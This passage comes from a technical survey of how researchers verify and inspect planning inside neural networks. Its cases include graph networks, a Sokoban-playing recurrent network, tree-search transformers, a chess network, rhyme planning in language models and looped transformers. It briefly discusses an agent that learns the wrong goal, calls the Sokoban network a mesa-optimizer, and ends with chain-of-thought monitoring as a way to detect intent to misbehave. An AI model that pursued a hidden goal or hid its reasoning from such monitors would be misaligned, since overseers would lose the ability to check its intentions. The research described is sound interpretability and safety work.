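Sälzer and Lange add that verification becomes impossible for node classifiers too if the specification can require a node connected to all the others. Many graph networks, including Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's, add such a node to speed up communication. The check of their discrete network is still valid, because the impossibility proof concerns networks that sum real-valued messages. Even for those networks, the proof only rules out a single method that works for all of them. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular one is correct.

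The limits also depend on how the network represents numbers and on its activation function. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025), drawing on work by Benedikt and colleagues, reports that whether any undirected graph produces a given result is undecidable when the network uses ReLU. The question becomes decidable if the activation function also has an upper limit.

Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits. For graph neural networks that do the same, *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) shows that verification is decidable but among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) shows that verification is also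 decidable but highly intractable for networks that pool information from the whole graph.

Fixed precision can also invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. A discrete graph network may make every transition correctly but add edge lengths in 32-bit floating point, which rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. It could then choose the longer of two very long routes. A complete proof has to account for rounding or limit the size of the numbers.

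### When there is no specification

All these methods check a network against a precise statement of what it should do. For some problems, one can instead check each answer the network gives. Suppose a route-finding network returns S–B–A–C on the four-node graph, and its memory holds the distances 0, 3, 1 and 4 for S, A, B and C. A short program can confirm that no edge would lower any of these distances and that the route's length equals the distance stored at C. This proves that no shorter route exists, however the network found its route. Readable memory can therefore make it possible to prove individual answers correct even when nobody can verify the network.

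It's easy to check whether a solution decoded from NeuroSAT satisfies every clause, but when NeuroSAT predicts that no solution exists, its output includes no proof to check.

Neither approach is enough for an agent that has learned its own goal. In the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, one might prove that the agent always takes the shortest route to the target set by its internal objective. An agent that pursues red objects instead of doors would satisfy this specification. A useful proof would also need a formal definition of the intended goal and a way to compare it with the objective inside the network.

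### Proofs about small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use an understanding of how a transformer works to prove how well it performs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copy what they attend to. On average, they were right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

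A brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues found a shorter proof that uses the structure of attention. If the network is correct on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on sequences that mix them. For example, the proof covers 5, 9, 2, 7 by checking sequences such as 5, 9, 5, 7 and 2, 9, 2, 7. This takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3 percent.

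Shorter proofs gave weaker results. The best of those that used more of the explanation needed about $2^{21}$ operations and proved an accuracy of at least 70.2 percent. Some others proved almost nothing. A short proof replaces parts of the network with simple approximations and has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst way. The errors mostly don't combine that way in the real network, but Gross and colleagues had no short explanation of why.

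The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could, in principle, build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The error bound $\varepsilon_l$ at layer *l* satisfies

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l ,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify an error and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. If each layer can triple an error, ten layers can magnify it 59,000 times. The method gave meaningful bounds for single layers of a small language model, but none for the whole model.

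The discrete graph network and the exact-learning system avoid this problem by rounding the memory to one of a finite set of values after each step, so a small error disappears before the next step. A standard transformer does not round its residual stream in this way. This difference helps explain why the graph network proofs can cover inputs of any size, while Gross and colleagues' proofs cover sequences of four numbers and allow some errors. The advantage comes as much from discrete values as from explicit memory.

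Even failed proofs can be informative. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the approach to networks that combine elements of a mathematical group. It proved useful bounds for a large share of them, and many of those without such bounds turned out not to fit the proposed explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) argues that listing every input and output of a layer explains nothing and becomes impractical for larger inputs.

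Other proofs about transformers make narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention, such as which positions receive the most, for all small changes to a given input. This can show that an observed mechanism isn't limited to one exact example, but it doesn't cover very different inputs.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) comes closer to the loss certificate for Bellman–Ford. If a transformer from the class it studies matches a target from the same class on all strings up to a certain length, it also matches on longer strings. This simplest version of the result requires checking every string up to that length. Even a two-symbol alphabet has about 2.2 trillion strings of up to 40 symbols.

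## Inspecting a recurrent network that plans in Sokoban

A network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban has no separate memory, but its hidden state is a stack of grids with the same layout as the game board. An inspector can therefore compare the numbers stored at a grid position with what later happens on the corresponding square. Researchers have decoded this network's plans, edited them and traced much of the mechanism that produces them. The network falls between networks with explicit memory and transformers.

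### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a room until every box is on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there and can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes on a 10 by 10 grid whose outer ring is wall.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues built their network from convolutional LSTMs. A convolutional LSTM keeps a state vector for every square of a grid, instead of the single flat vector of an ordinary LSTM. It updates each vector from the 3 by 3 patch around its square, using the same weights (called a kernel) everywhere. The version that most researchers study has three layers, each with 32 numbers per square. Each of these numbers, taken across the whole board, forms a grid called a channel, so the network has 96 channels.

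Before each move, the network runs the whole stack *f* three times on the same view of the board:

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t) .$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded board, $s_t$ is the hidden state after the move's computation, and each run of *f* is called a tick. Three ticks of three layers let information spread about nine squares per move. A pooled summary of each layer also reaches every square at once. A small feedforward network then maps the final grid to one of four moves.

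The design includes no simulator of the game. Guez and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels and a small penalty for every step. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of new levels and lost only 3.5 percent in performance on levels with seven boxes. When they forced it to wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5 percent more of a harder set of levels. They treated these results as signs of planning, but they defined planning only by behaviour, so the results can't rule out that the network used stored heuristics.

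### Decoding the plan and changing it

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) looked for evidence of planning inside the network. The researchers, most of them at FAR.AI, retrained the network for two billion steps. They then trained a linear probe on the 192 numbers that the three layers store for each square, to predict in which direction, if any, a box would next leave that square. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false predictions, was 86.4 out of 100. The probe predicted over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead. A similar probe for the agent's moves scored 72.3.

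To test whether the network used this plan, they changed the state *h* at a square just enough to raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a level *α*:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h) ,$$

where *p* is the probe's weight vector for that direction. Across about 24,000 cases, the box went in the chosen direction 49.3 percent of the time. Edits seemed to fail mainly when they would have pushed a box somewhere it would get stuck. The 82.5 percent success rate given earlier is a best case, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. For the agent's own moves, the average was only 7.1 percent.

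Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a separately trained network of the same design at the same time. They trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter a square, and the other predicted where a box would next go from it. Both did far better than probes trained on the raw board, a kind of control that the DNC block-puzzle result lacks. Adding the surrounding squares to a probe's input hardly improved its predictions, so the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

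Bush and colleagues then built 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 in which the routes were for the agent and 200 in which they were for a box. Each set of 200 contained 25 designs in eight rotated or reflected versions. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for these edits and for random vectors of similar size.

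| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vector | Agent's path: random vector | Box's path: probe vector | Box's path: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe vectors did much better than the random vectors. But the random vectors sometimes worked surprisingly well, and their results varied widely, so just disturbing the short route may be enough on some levels.

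Edits to the agent's path worked far better in Bush and colleagues' experiment than in FAR.AI's, probably because the tests differed. Bush and colleagues edited several squares, repeated the edits at every step and used levels with an obvious alternative route. The FAR.AI researchers edited only the current square on standard hard levels, where the agent is often pushing a box. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

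Drawing the decoded directions as arrows on the board shows how plans form. Bush and colleagues saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and saw the network abandon routes that turned out to be blocked. They compared this to bidirectional search, which looks for a path from both ends. These observations came from selected examples. The researchers also measured the decoded plans over 1,000 games in which the agent had to wait for five steps, and found that the plans became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

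The network continues its plan from one move to the next. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks that run the stack only once per move. Two-layer networks that carried their state forward solved 98.5 percent of levels, against 52.9 percent for two-layer networks trained without carried state but with the same computation per move. The team also applied the agent-move probe to networks of different depths on 906 levels. A four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but a two-layer network caught up within a few moves. The team probed only one network of each depth and did not edit the plans.

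### Moving in circles to gain time

The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* examined 13,702 of these cycles and proposed that the cycles give the network time to improve its plan. Most cycles began within the first five steps of a level. On hard levels, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51 at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 at the same point in other games. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them.

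More direct evidence came from experiments that gave the network this time through waiting instead of cycling. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of early cycles. The researchers also replaced individual cycles with equally long waits. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. They also retrained the network with a waiting action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty, the more waiting replaced walking in circles, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same.

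These experiments make it very likely that most cycles serve to gain computing time, though some may be accidents. The researchers found little sign that the network represents being in a cycle. A probe for this scored 31, while always answering yes scored 13. An inspector who relied on that probe would have missed behaviour that was obvious from watching the game.

Extra time mainly prevents hasty moves. On levels that the network solved only after waiting, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. With six extra steps, the network solved 6.9 percent of levels it had previously failed, but it also failed 2.2 percent of levels it had previously solved.

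### Larger puzzles

The grid part of the network can run on a board of any size, but its output layer accepts only 10 by 10 boards. The FAR.AI researchers replaced that layer with probes for the next move, pooled over the board. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that fit within 10 by 10. Many of these levels came from collections much harder than the training levels, so the low scores don't measure the effect of size alone. The largest solved levels had three to four times the area of the training boards.

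A simpler test isolated the effect of distance. On levels where boxes must travel through a series of parallel corridors, the network succeeded on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on every larger one, however much time it was given. Researchers found the reason only after examining the network's weights.

### Path channels

A probe combines many channels, some of which may only correlate with the plan. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead inspected each of the FAR.AI network's 96 channels. They found that 59 are path channels, in which activity at a square indicates the direction a box or the agent will take from there. They tested their labels by changing channels at 10,000 moments in play and checking whether this made the agent take a different move that they had chosen.

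| Group | Channels | Meaning of activity at a square | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave in this direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave in this direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of planned directions | not given |
| Next move, at the agent | 4 | The agent is about to move this way | 98.9% |
| Next move, whole board | 4 | The same, copied to every square | 99.7% |
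| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | not given |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown | not given |

The scores near 100 percent are weak evidence about planning, because those channels feed almost directly into the output. The agent-movement score is more informative, because edits based on the older probe had worked far less often. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the older probe had put weight on channels that predicted the agent's moves without causing them.

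They also tested which channels carry the plan from move to move. They replaced the stored values in some channels with values computed from the previous board alone, which removed anything built up over earlier moves. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels and 41.3 percent for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The path channels therefore hold most, but not all, of the remembered plan.

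Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, while others reach up to about 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and the network then transfers it to the short-term channel.

### One plan from proposal to choice

Taufeeque and colleagues traced a plan on a 20 by 20 level where the most direct continuation leads to a dead end. The encoder first creates short pieces of plan at the box and the target. Other kernels then extend these pieces from both ends. For pushes to the right, leaving out the LSTM's gates, the new activity *a* at column *x* is roughly

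$$a(x) \leftarrow w_f\, a(x-1) + w_b\, a(x+1) + \text{turns} + \text{walls and targets} .$$

The weight $w_f$ extends a route forward, and $w_b$ extends it backward from where it should end. Turning kernels pass activity to a channel for another direction. They are weaker than the straight-line kernels, so a plan tends to continue straight until something stops it.

The network extended its plan backward from the target to a junction, where the route could continue up the board or turn left. It extended the route straight up to a wall, then turned and reached a second wall, where it produced strong negative activity. The kernels that had extended the route carried this activity back along it, weakening the choice made at the junction. By the ninth move, the network had switched to a valid route. When the researchers made the activity at the second wall positive, the network kept a plan that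 ran through the wall.

The network chooses between two open routes differently. In another Sokoban level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the channels at first. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so a slight advantage grows until only one direction remains. In this case "down" remained because its channel reinforces itself more strongly. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

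To carry out the plan, the network copies each box push into an agent-movement channel, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand. The next-move channels then select the direction at the agent's current position. After each move, the new view of the board cancels the part of the plan that the agent just completed.

This account explains the failures on large boards. Activity fades as it travels, and on the small training boards it never had to travel far. If a signal kept 80 percent of its strength per square, only 3.5 percent would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the share kept per square to 96 percent, leaving 54 percent after 15 squares. The real network is more complicated than this. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update its hidden state by 1.2, and the network then solved the corridor levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40 by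 40 version of the dead-end level. A factor of 1.4 made the activity chaotic and trapped the plan in a loop, as one might expect if signals grow as they travel.

The later version of the paper also examined networks trained from four other random seeds. All had path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same inhibition between directions. In the main network, this inhibition appeared after about 19 million training steps, less than 1 percent of the total.

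### What the researchers claim now

The full title of the first version included the phrase "a transition model and value function". A transition model predicts the state that follows each action, and a value function estimates future reward. The later version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, omits both terms from its title but says the network has some components of a transition model, because the kernels place activity where a push would lead and make it negative at walls. This claim is narrower because nothing in the network has been shown to predict a complete future board.

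In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides presenting the work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also now call path activity only "sort of a value function". The activity does spread positive and negative signals along a route and help decide between routes. But every step reduces the reward, so a true value function would give longer routes lower values, and the path channels don't.

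The network usually prefers shorter routes because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by planting two partly finished routes in the starting state. When both had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. This preference comes from the timing of the computation, so someone looking for a stored number that represents route length would not find it.

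This may also explain an earlier negative result. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by evaluating several plans and picking the best, partly because the study could not find a value for each plan. The later work found competing routes, but the network compares them square by square and never seems to score a complete solution. The researchers still call the network a mesa-optimizer.

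It is still unclear what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Small, apparently irrelevant changes to the level can also alter its route. For unknown reasons, plans tend to grow toward nearby boxes and targets instead of in every direction. In one level, the agent keeps swapping two boxes on the same target, removing one to make room for the other.

### What the grid contributed

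The grid layout made the network much easier to inspect because researchers knew where to look for information about a square and could learn how a plan spreads over the entire board from a few small kernels. A graph network offers the same advantages. Individual channels were so readable that sparse autoencoders, a common tool for separating mixed signals in activations, produced no clearer features.

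Even with this layout, the researchers had to calculate the shifts of many channels, which were offset from the board by a square or two. They also had to find out which channels held the plan. An LSTM's cell state is meant for long-term storage, but replacing it with its average at the start of every move reduced performance by only 21 percent. Doing the same to the layers' outputs left the network unable to solve any level.

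Information that doesn't belong to a particular square on the board was harder to find. A probe that read the whole grid explained 98 to 99.7 percent of the variation in the network's estimate of future reward, depending on the layer, while probes that read one square at a time explained 41 to 79 percent. The order in which the agent will move the boxes also has no single location, and it is among the things researchers understand least.

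A network can have a readable plan without recurrence. The FAR.AI researchers trained a ResNet, which keeps the grid layout but carries nothing over from one move to the next, and a probe predicted its box moves with an F1 score of 84.5. Its plan developed from layer to layer but did not improve with more moves. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of planning in such a network. The grid layout therefore accounts for much of the plan's readability, while recurrence lets the network keep improving the plan.

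It is unknown how much harder inspection would be without the grid. Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network with flat state vectors, but it solved only 74 percent of levels, and a flat network did not improve with extra waiting time. The grid layout evidently helps a network learn to plan and also helps people read the plan. To measure its effect on inspection alone, researchers would need a network that plays equally well but stores its plan in a form that doesn't follow the layout of the board.

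## Inspecting planning in transformers

The Sokoban network keeps its plan for a square at that square. A transformer's design doesn't set aside any vectors for plans, so a researcher has to guess where a plan might be and then test the guess.

The contents of the vectors are also hard to separate. Researchers usually assume that a transformer represents each feature, such as "this line will end in *rabbit*", as a direction in its vectors. If feature *j* has direction $f_j$ (of length 1) and strength $a_j$, then measuring feature 1 in the combined vector *h* gives

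$$f_1 \cdot h = a_1 + \sum_{j \ne 1} a_j\,(f_1 \cdot f_j) .$$

The unwanted sum is guaranteed to be zero only if all the directions are at right angles, and a vector of 768 numbers allows at most 768 such directions. If a network has more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. With an overlap of 0.1, a second feature of strength 5 shifts the reading of the first by 0.5. The intersections in the taxi model shared dimensions in this way.

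The limited number of layers partly helps inspection, because the computation behind one token (a word or piece of a word) passes through a few dozen stages at most, and an inspector can examine each of them. But a network with too few layers for a step-by-step procedure may combine several methods, and then no single description fits all of its behaviour.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in binary trees of 16 nodes (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*). The network receives the edges of a tree, a leaf as the goal, and the root, and must then output the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. It got the complete path right for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

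The network works backwards from the goal. In a tree with edges 1→2, 1→3, 3→4, 3→5 and 5→6, with root 1 and goal 6, the first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position for 6 now also holds 5. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the network will produce its answer. In the second layer, attention finds the edge that ends at 6 and copies its start, 5, to the last position. The third layer finds 3 and the fourth finds the root. Since 3 is the node just after the root on this path, the network outputs 3.

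Probes supported the first stage of this account. Before the first layer, a linear probe at an edge's end position could hardly decode the whole edge (F1 of 0.11, where 1 is perfect). After that layer, it decoded every edge. To test the later stages, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped attention outputs between trees. They replaced a layer's output with the one it had produced on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the layer only passes on that node, the swap should do no harm. They scored each swap by how much of the network's performance survived:

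$$\frac{L_{\text{swapped}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}} ,$$

where each *L* is a test loss and "random" means a network that gives every node equal probability. The result was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges, which is as far as five layers can climb. This is a demanding test, because the swap changes almost everything else about the tree.

For longer paths, the network climbs from several nodes at once. It stores the resulting pieces of path at otherwise unneeded positions, such as commas, and later joins them to the chain that starts at the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens and describe them as working memory. A probe decoded the stored pieces with an F1 of 92.8 out of 100. Replacing the contents of the register tokens with those from another tree didn't change answers for paths of up to four edges and hardly changed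 them for paths of five, but it changed them considerably for longer paths.

The transformer had therefore formed a small memory at token positions that nobody had reserved for storage. An inspector could not have found it by reading the text, because seeing a comma gives no information about the piece of path stored at its position.

The network also uses a stored heuristic. If it can't trace the path, it favours children of the current node that are not leaves, since a path that has to continue can't pass through a leaf. The last two layers apply this heuristic, and the backward-chaining account misdescribes them on long paths. Brinkmann and colleagues also limited their analysis to inputs that list the edges from the leaves upward, although they had trained the network on shuffled lists. They gave no proof that covers all trees, and the proofs about small transformers described earlier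 concern other tasks.

It is doubtful whether backward chaining counts as search, because every node in a tree has only one parent, so a network that climbs from the goal never has to compare alternatives. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the same property in a theoretical study of shallow transformers that write down their steps. To find the path from root to goal, the transformer first writes the path from goal to root and then reverses it.

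### Graphs with more than one way forward

In a general graph, a vertex can have several neighbours in either direction, so working backwards doesn't remove the need to explore. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that small transformers learned to determine whether one vertex can be reached from another, a problem called graph connectivity, when given the right training distribution. The researchers extracted the computation from a trained model and found that it computes the set of reachable vertices for every vertex in parallel, enlarging these sets at each layer.

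The reach of these sets can double with each layer. If each vertex's set covers everything within two edges, combining it with the sets of those vertices covers four edges, and the next layer can cover eight. Ten doublings would extend the reach from one edge to about a thousand, while a network that climbs one edge per layer would gain only ten edges in ten layers. Brinkmann and colleagues' network partly uses the same idea when it joins stored paths. This doubling may also explain why transformers often don't run textbook algorithms, which mostly take many small steps in sequence.

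The transformers had more difficulty learning the task on larger graphs. Neither adding parameters nor letting the network write out its search steps solved the problem. The researchers suggest that scale alone will not produce robust search. But their experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on one problem, so they don't show what a large language model can learn from far more varied data.

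Later theory is more encouraging about written search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyses how transformers carry out and learn depth-first search on directed graphs when they write down each step. Depth-first search has to keep track of visited nodes and the branches to return to after a dead end, and the written steps can hold this information. The paper also examines how additional layers make the search more efficient. Such results show that training can find a search procedure under stated assumptions, but an inspector would still have to examine a given network to find out whether it had learned one.

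### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It chooses a move in a single pass and still has a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It learned to imitate the results of an earlier model's tree searches, and could have done so by looking ahead or by recognizing patterns on the board.

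The network has a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers guessed that it represents a future move in the vectors for the squares that the move involves. To test this, they needed positions that are hard to judge by pattern recognition alone. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version did not.

Their main method was activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input, here a slightly altered board. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, since these are more likely to affect look-ahead than simple heuristics. They measured damage as the drop in the log odds of the best move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A drop of 1.88 would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent.

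"Third move" below means the player's own next move, after the opponent's reply.

| Change to the network | Drop in log odds of the best move |
|---|---|
| Replace the vector on the third move's target square, layer 10 | 1.88 on average |
| Replace the most influential of the 61 squares not otherwise involved, layer 10 | 0.55 on average |
| Set one attention value to zero, layer 12 | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
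| Block information leaving the third move's target square in heads for that piece type | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles |

The third row concerns one of about 1.5 million attention values, which controls how much information one attention head passes from the target square of the third move to that of the first. Removing it did far more damage than removing the other 4,095 values in that head. The last row concerns heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Blocking them should prevent the network from computing what a piece could do after the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Jenner and colleagues ran this test only on puzzles whose best line continues beyond three moves.

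They also decoded the third move with a probe modelled on the head from layer 12. The probe compares the vector of each square *y* with the vector at the first move's target square $t_1$:

$$P(t_3 = y) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top} A\, h_{t_1} + c\big) ,$$

where the matrix *A* and the number *c* come from training. It picked the right target square in 92 percent of puzzles, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random weights. A random network is a fairly easy baseline. The weaker trained network would be a harder one, because it has learned ordinary chess patterns but can't solve these puzzles.

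The evidence that Leela uses information about future moves is strong, but it comes from a narrow set of positions. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move. This usually happens because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker where the squares differed. Jenner and colleagues could not describe the algorithm precisely. They also followed only the best line, so they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

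*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that a chess network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at different distances. This behaviour varied greatly between positions. Considering several lines is an important part of search, but a full demonstration of search would also show how the network evaluates each line and how those evaluations determine its choice of move.

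Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on puzzles where the network seems to have "forgotten" the right answer, to test whether its look-ahead failed or something else overrode it. According to the paper's full title, learned priors override look-ahead. An inspector could therefore decode a good plan from such a network and still mispredict its move. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers traced the path from the stored plan to the chosen move.

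### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models have no board, so researchers looked for tasks in which a later word has to satisfy a known constraint. Rhyming couplets are the best-known case. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose rhyme words in advance. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the second line differently.

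A model can produce a rhyme without planning, by writing most of the line and then looking back at the word to rhyme with. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore set two conditions for what they call latent planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word or concept, and this representation must also influence the words leading up to that word or concept. For example, if a model plans to write "accountant", it should write "an" before it instead of "a".

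A study of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters found that their ability to plan increased with size. In models that planned, features for "accountant" caused the model to write "an". Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were less successful but had early forms of this mechanism. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

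In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. A linear probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and the signal was stronger in larger models. Replacing the activations there with activations from other runs showed that only the largest Gemma model they mention, with 27 billion parameters, relied on the information at the line break. In that model, the position that determined the rhyme shifted from the earlier rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads accounted for about 90 percent of this shift. The other models took the rhyme from the earlier word throughout, and changing the activations at the line break had almost no effect on them.

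A study that used only probes would have reported planning in every family. The probe succeeded because the first line already limits the possible rhymes, and a network can encode this at the line break without using it later. The same problem affects the probe on the DNC's block puzzle.

*What's the plan?* (2026) seems to contradict Ma and Rui, because it reports planning in even the smallest models it considers, though in a weaker form. Its method was different. It steered models by adding the difference between two average activations, which can be written as

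$$h' = h + \alpha\,\big(\bar{h}_{A} - \bar{h}_{B}\big) ,$$

where $\bar{h}_A$ and $\bar{h}_B$ are averages over texts with different rhymes or answers. This simple edit changed the rhyme, and the researchers also measured how early in the line the change had an effect. Steering shows that a model can act on a signal for a future rhyme. Patching shows whether it depends on the signal that it normally stores at a particular place. A model could respond to the first and have no need of the second, so both results can be correct.

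None of these studies shows a language model comparing possible lines before it writes one. A model could choose "rabbit" by directly associating it with "grab it" and then write a line that leads to it. That would be planning in the sense Hanna and Ameisen use, but not in the stricter sense of searching over sequences of future actions. Their findings also concern short tasks chosen because the researchers could tell what a plan would look like. Researchers know much less about how a model might represent a plan for writing a program or a long argument, where no single word stands for the goal.

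### Transformers that reuse their layers

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times, so it doesn't have to relearn the same update at each depth. A block of four layers that runs eight times gives 32 layers of computation with the weights of four. This makes it more like a graph network, which also applies one learned update repeatedly to its stored vectors. The vectors still don't have assigned meanings, but an inspector who understands one pass through the block understands the rule for every pass.

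Looped models now exist outside the laboratory. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*).

In many looped language models, the vectors settle into a fixed cycle. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), each layer in the block then has its own stable attention pattern. This makes the model easier to inspect, because later cycles repeat the same stages. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that models without this stability fail when they run for more loops than in training. A stable network can still fail, because it can settle on a wrong answer, as some DNCs did.

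*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) comes closer to recovering a procedure. The researchers recorded the vector at the answer position after each loop and estimated how often the network moved from one internal state to another. They also traced how training examples influenced individual loops. For some problems and inputs, the network carried out a finite-state algorithm, which steps through a limited set of states. The algorithm also worked on longer inputs.

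A finite set of states also made Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's graph network verifiable, but the design of their network rules out any other state. In a looped transformer, the states are an inspector's summary of continuous vectors seen in particular runs, and an unusual input could produce a vector that matches none of them. Guaranteeing that the summary always holds would require rounding the vectors to the allowed states after every loop or proving that they always stay close enough to those states.

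Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, write that the analysis of these models is in its infancy. They examined eight models from four families and distinguished two designs. In one, the block receives the prompt again on every loop. In the other, later loops get the prompt only through the vectors that earlier loops pass on. The second design leaves fewer places to look, because anything a later loop uses must be in those vectors. But the vectors may be more crowded, since they have to hold both the problem and the partial solution.

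### Written reasoning as explicit memory

Most large language models today have a memory that people can read. Before answering, they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, and refer back to it as they continue. This text is separate from the weights, each token has its own location, and attention acts as the read head. Unlike a DNC, the model can only add to this memory, so everything it wrote remains available. A model with 50 layers that writes 100 tokens of reasoning can also run a computation through up to 5,000 layers, because it can feed each written result back into the first layer.

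In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several leading AI companies and other organizations call a model's written chain of thought a unique opportunity to detect an intention to misbehave, though they add that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and final answers.

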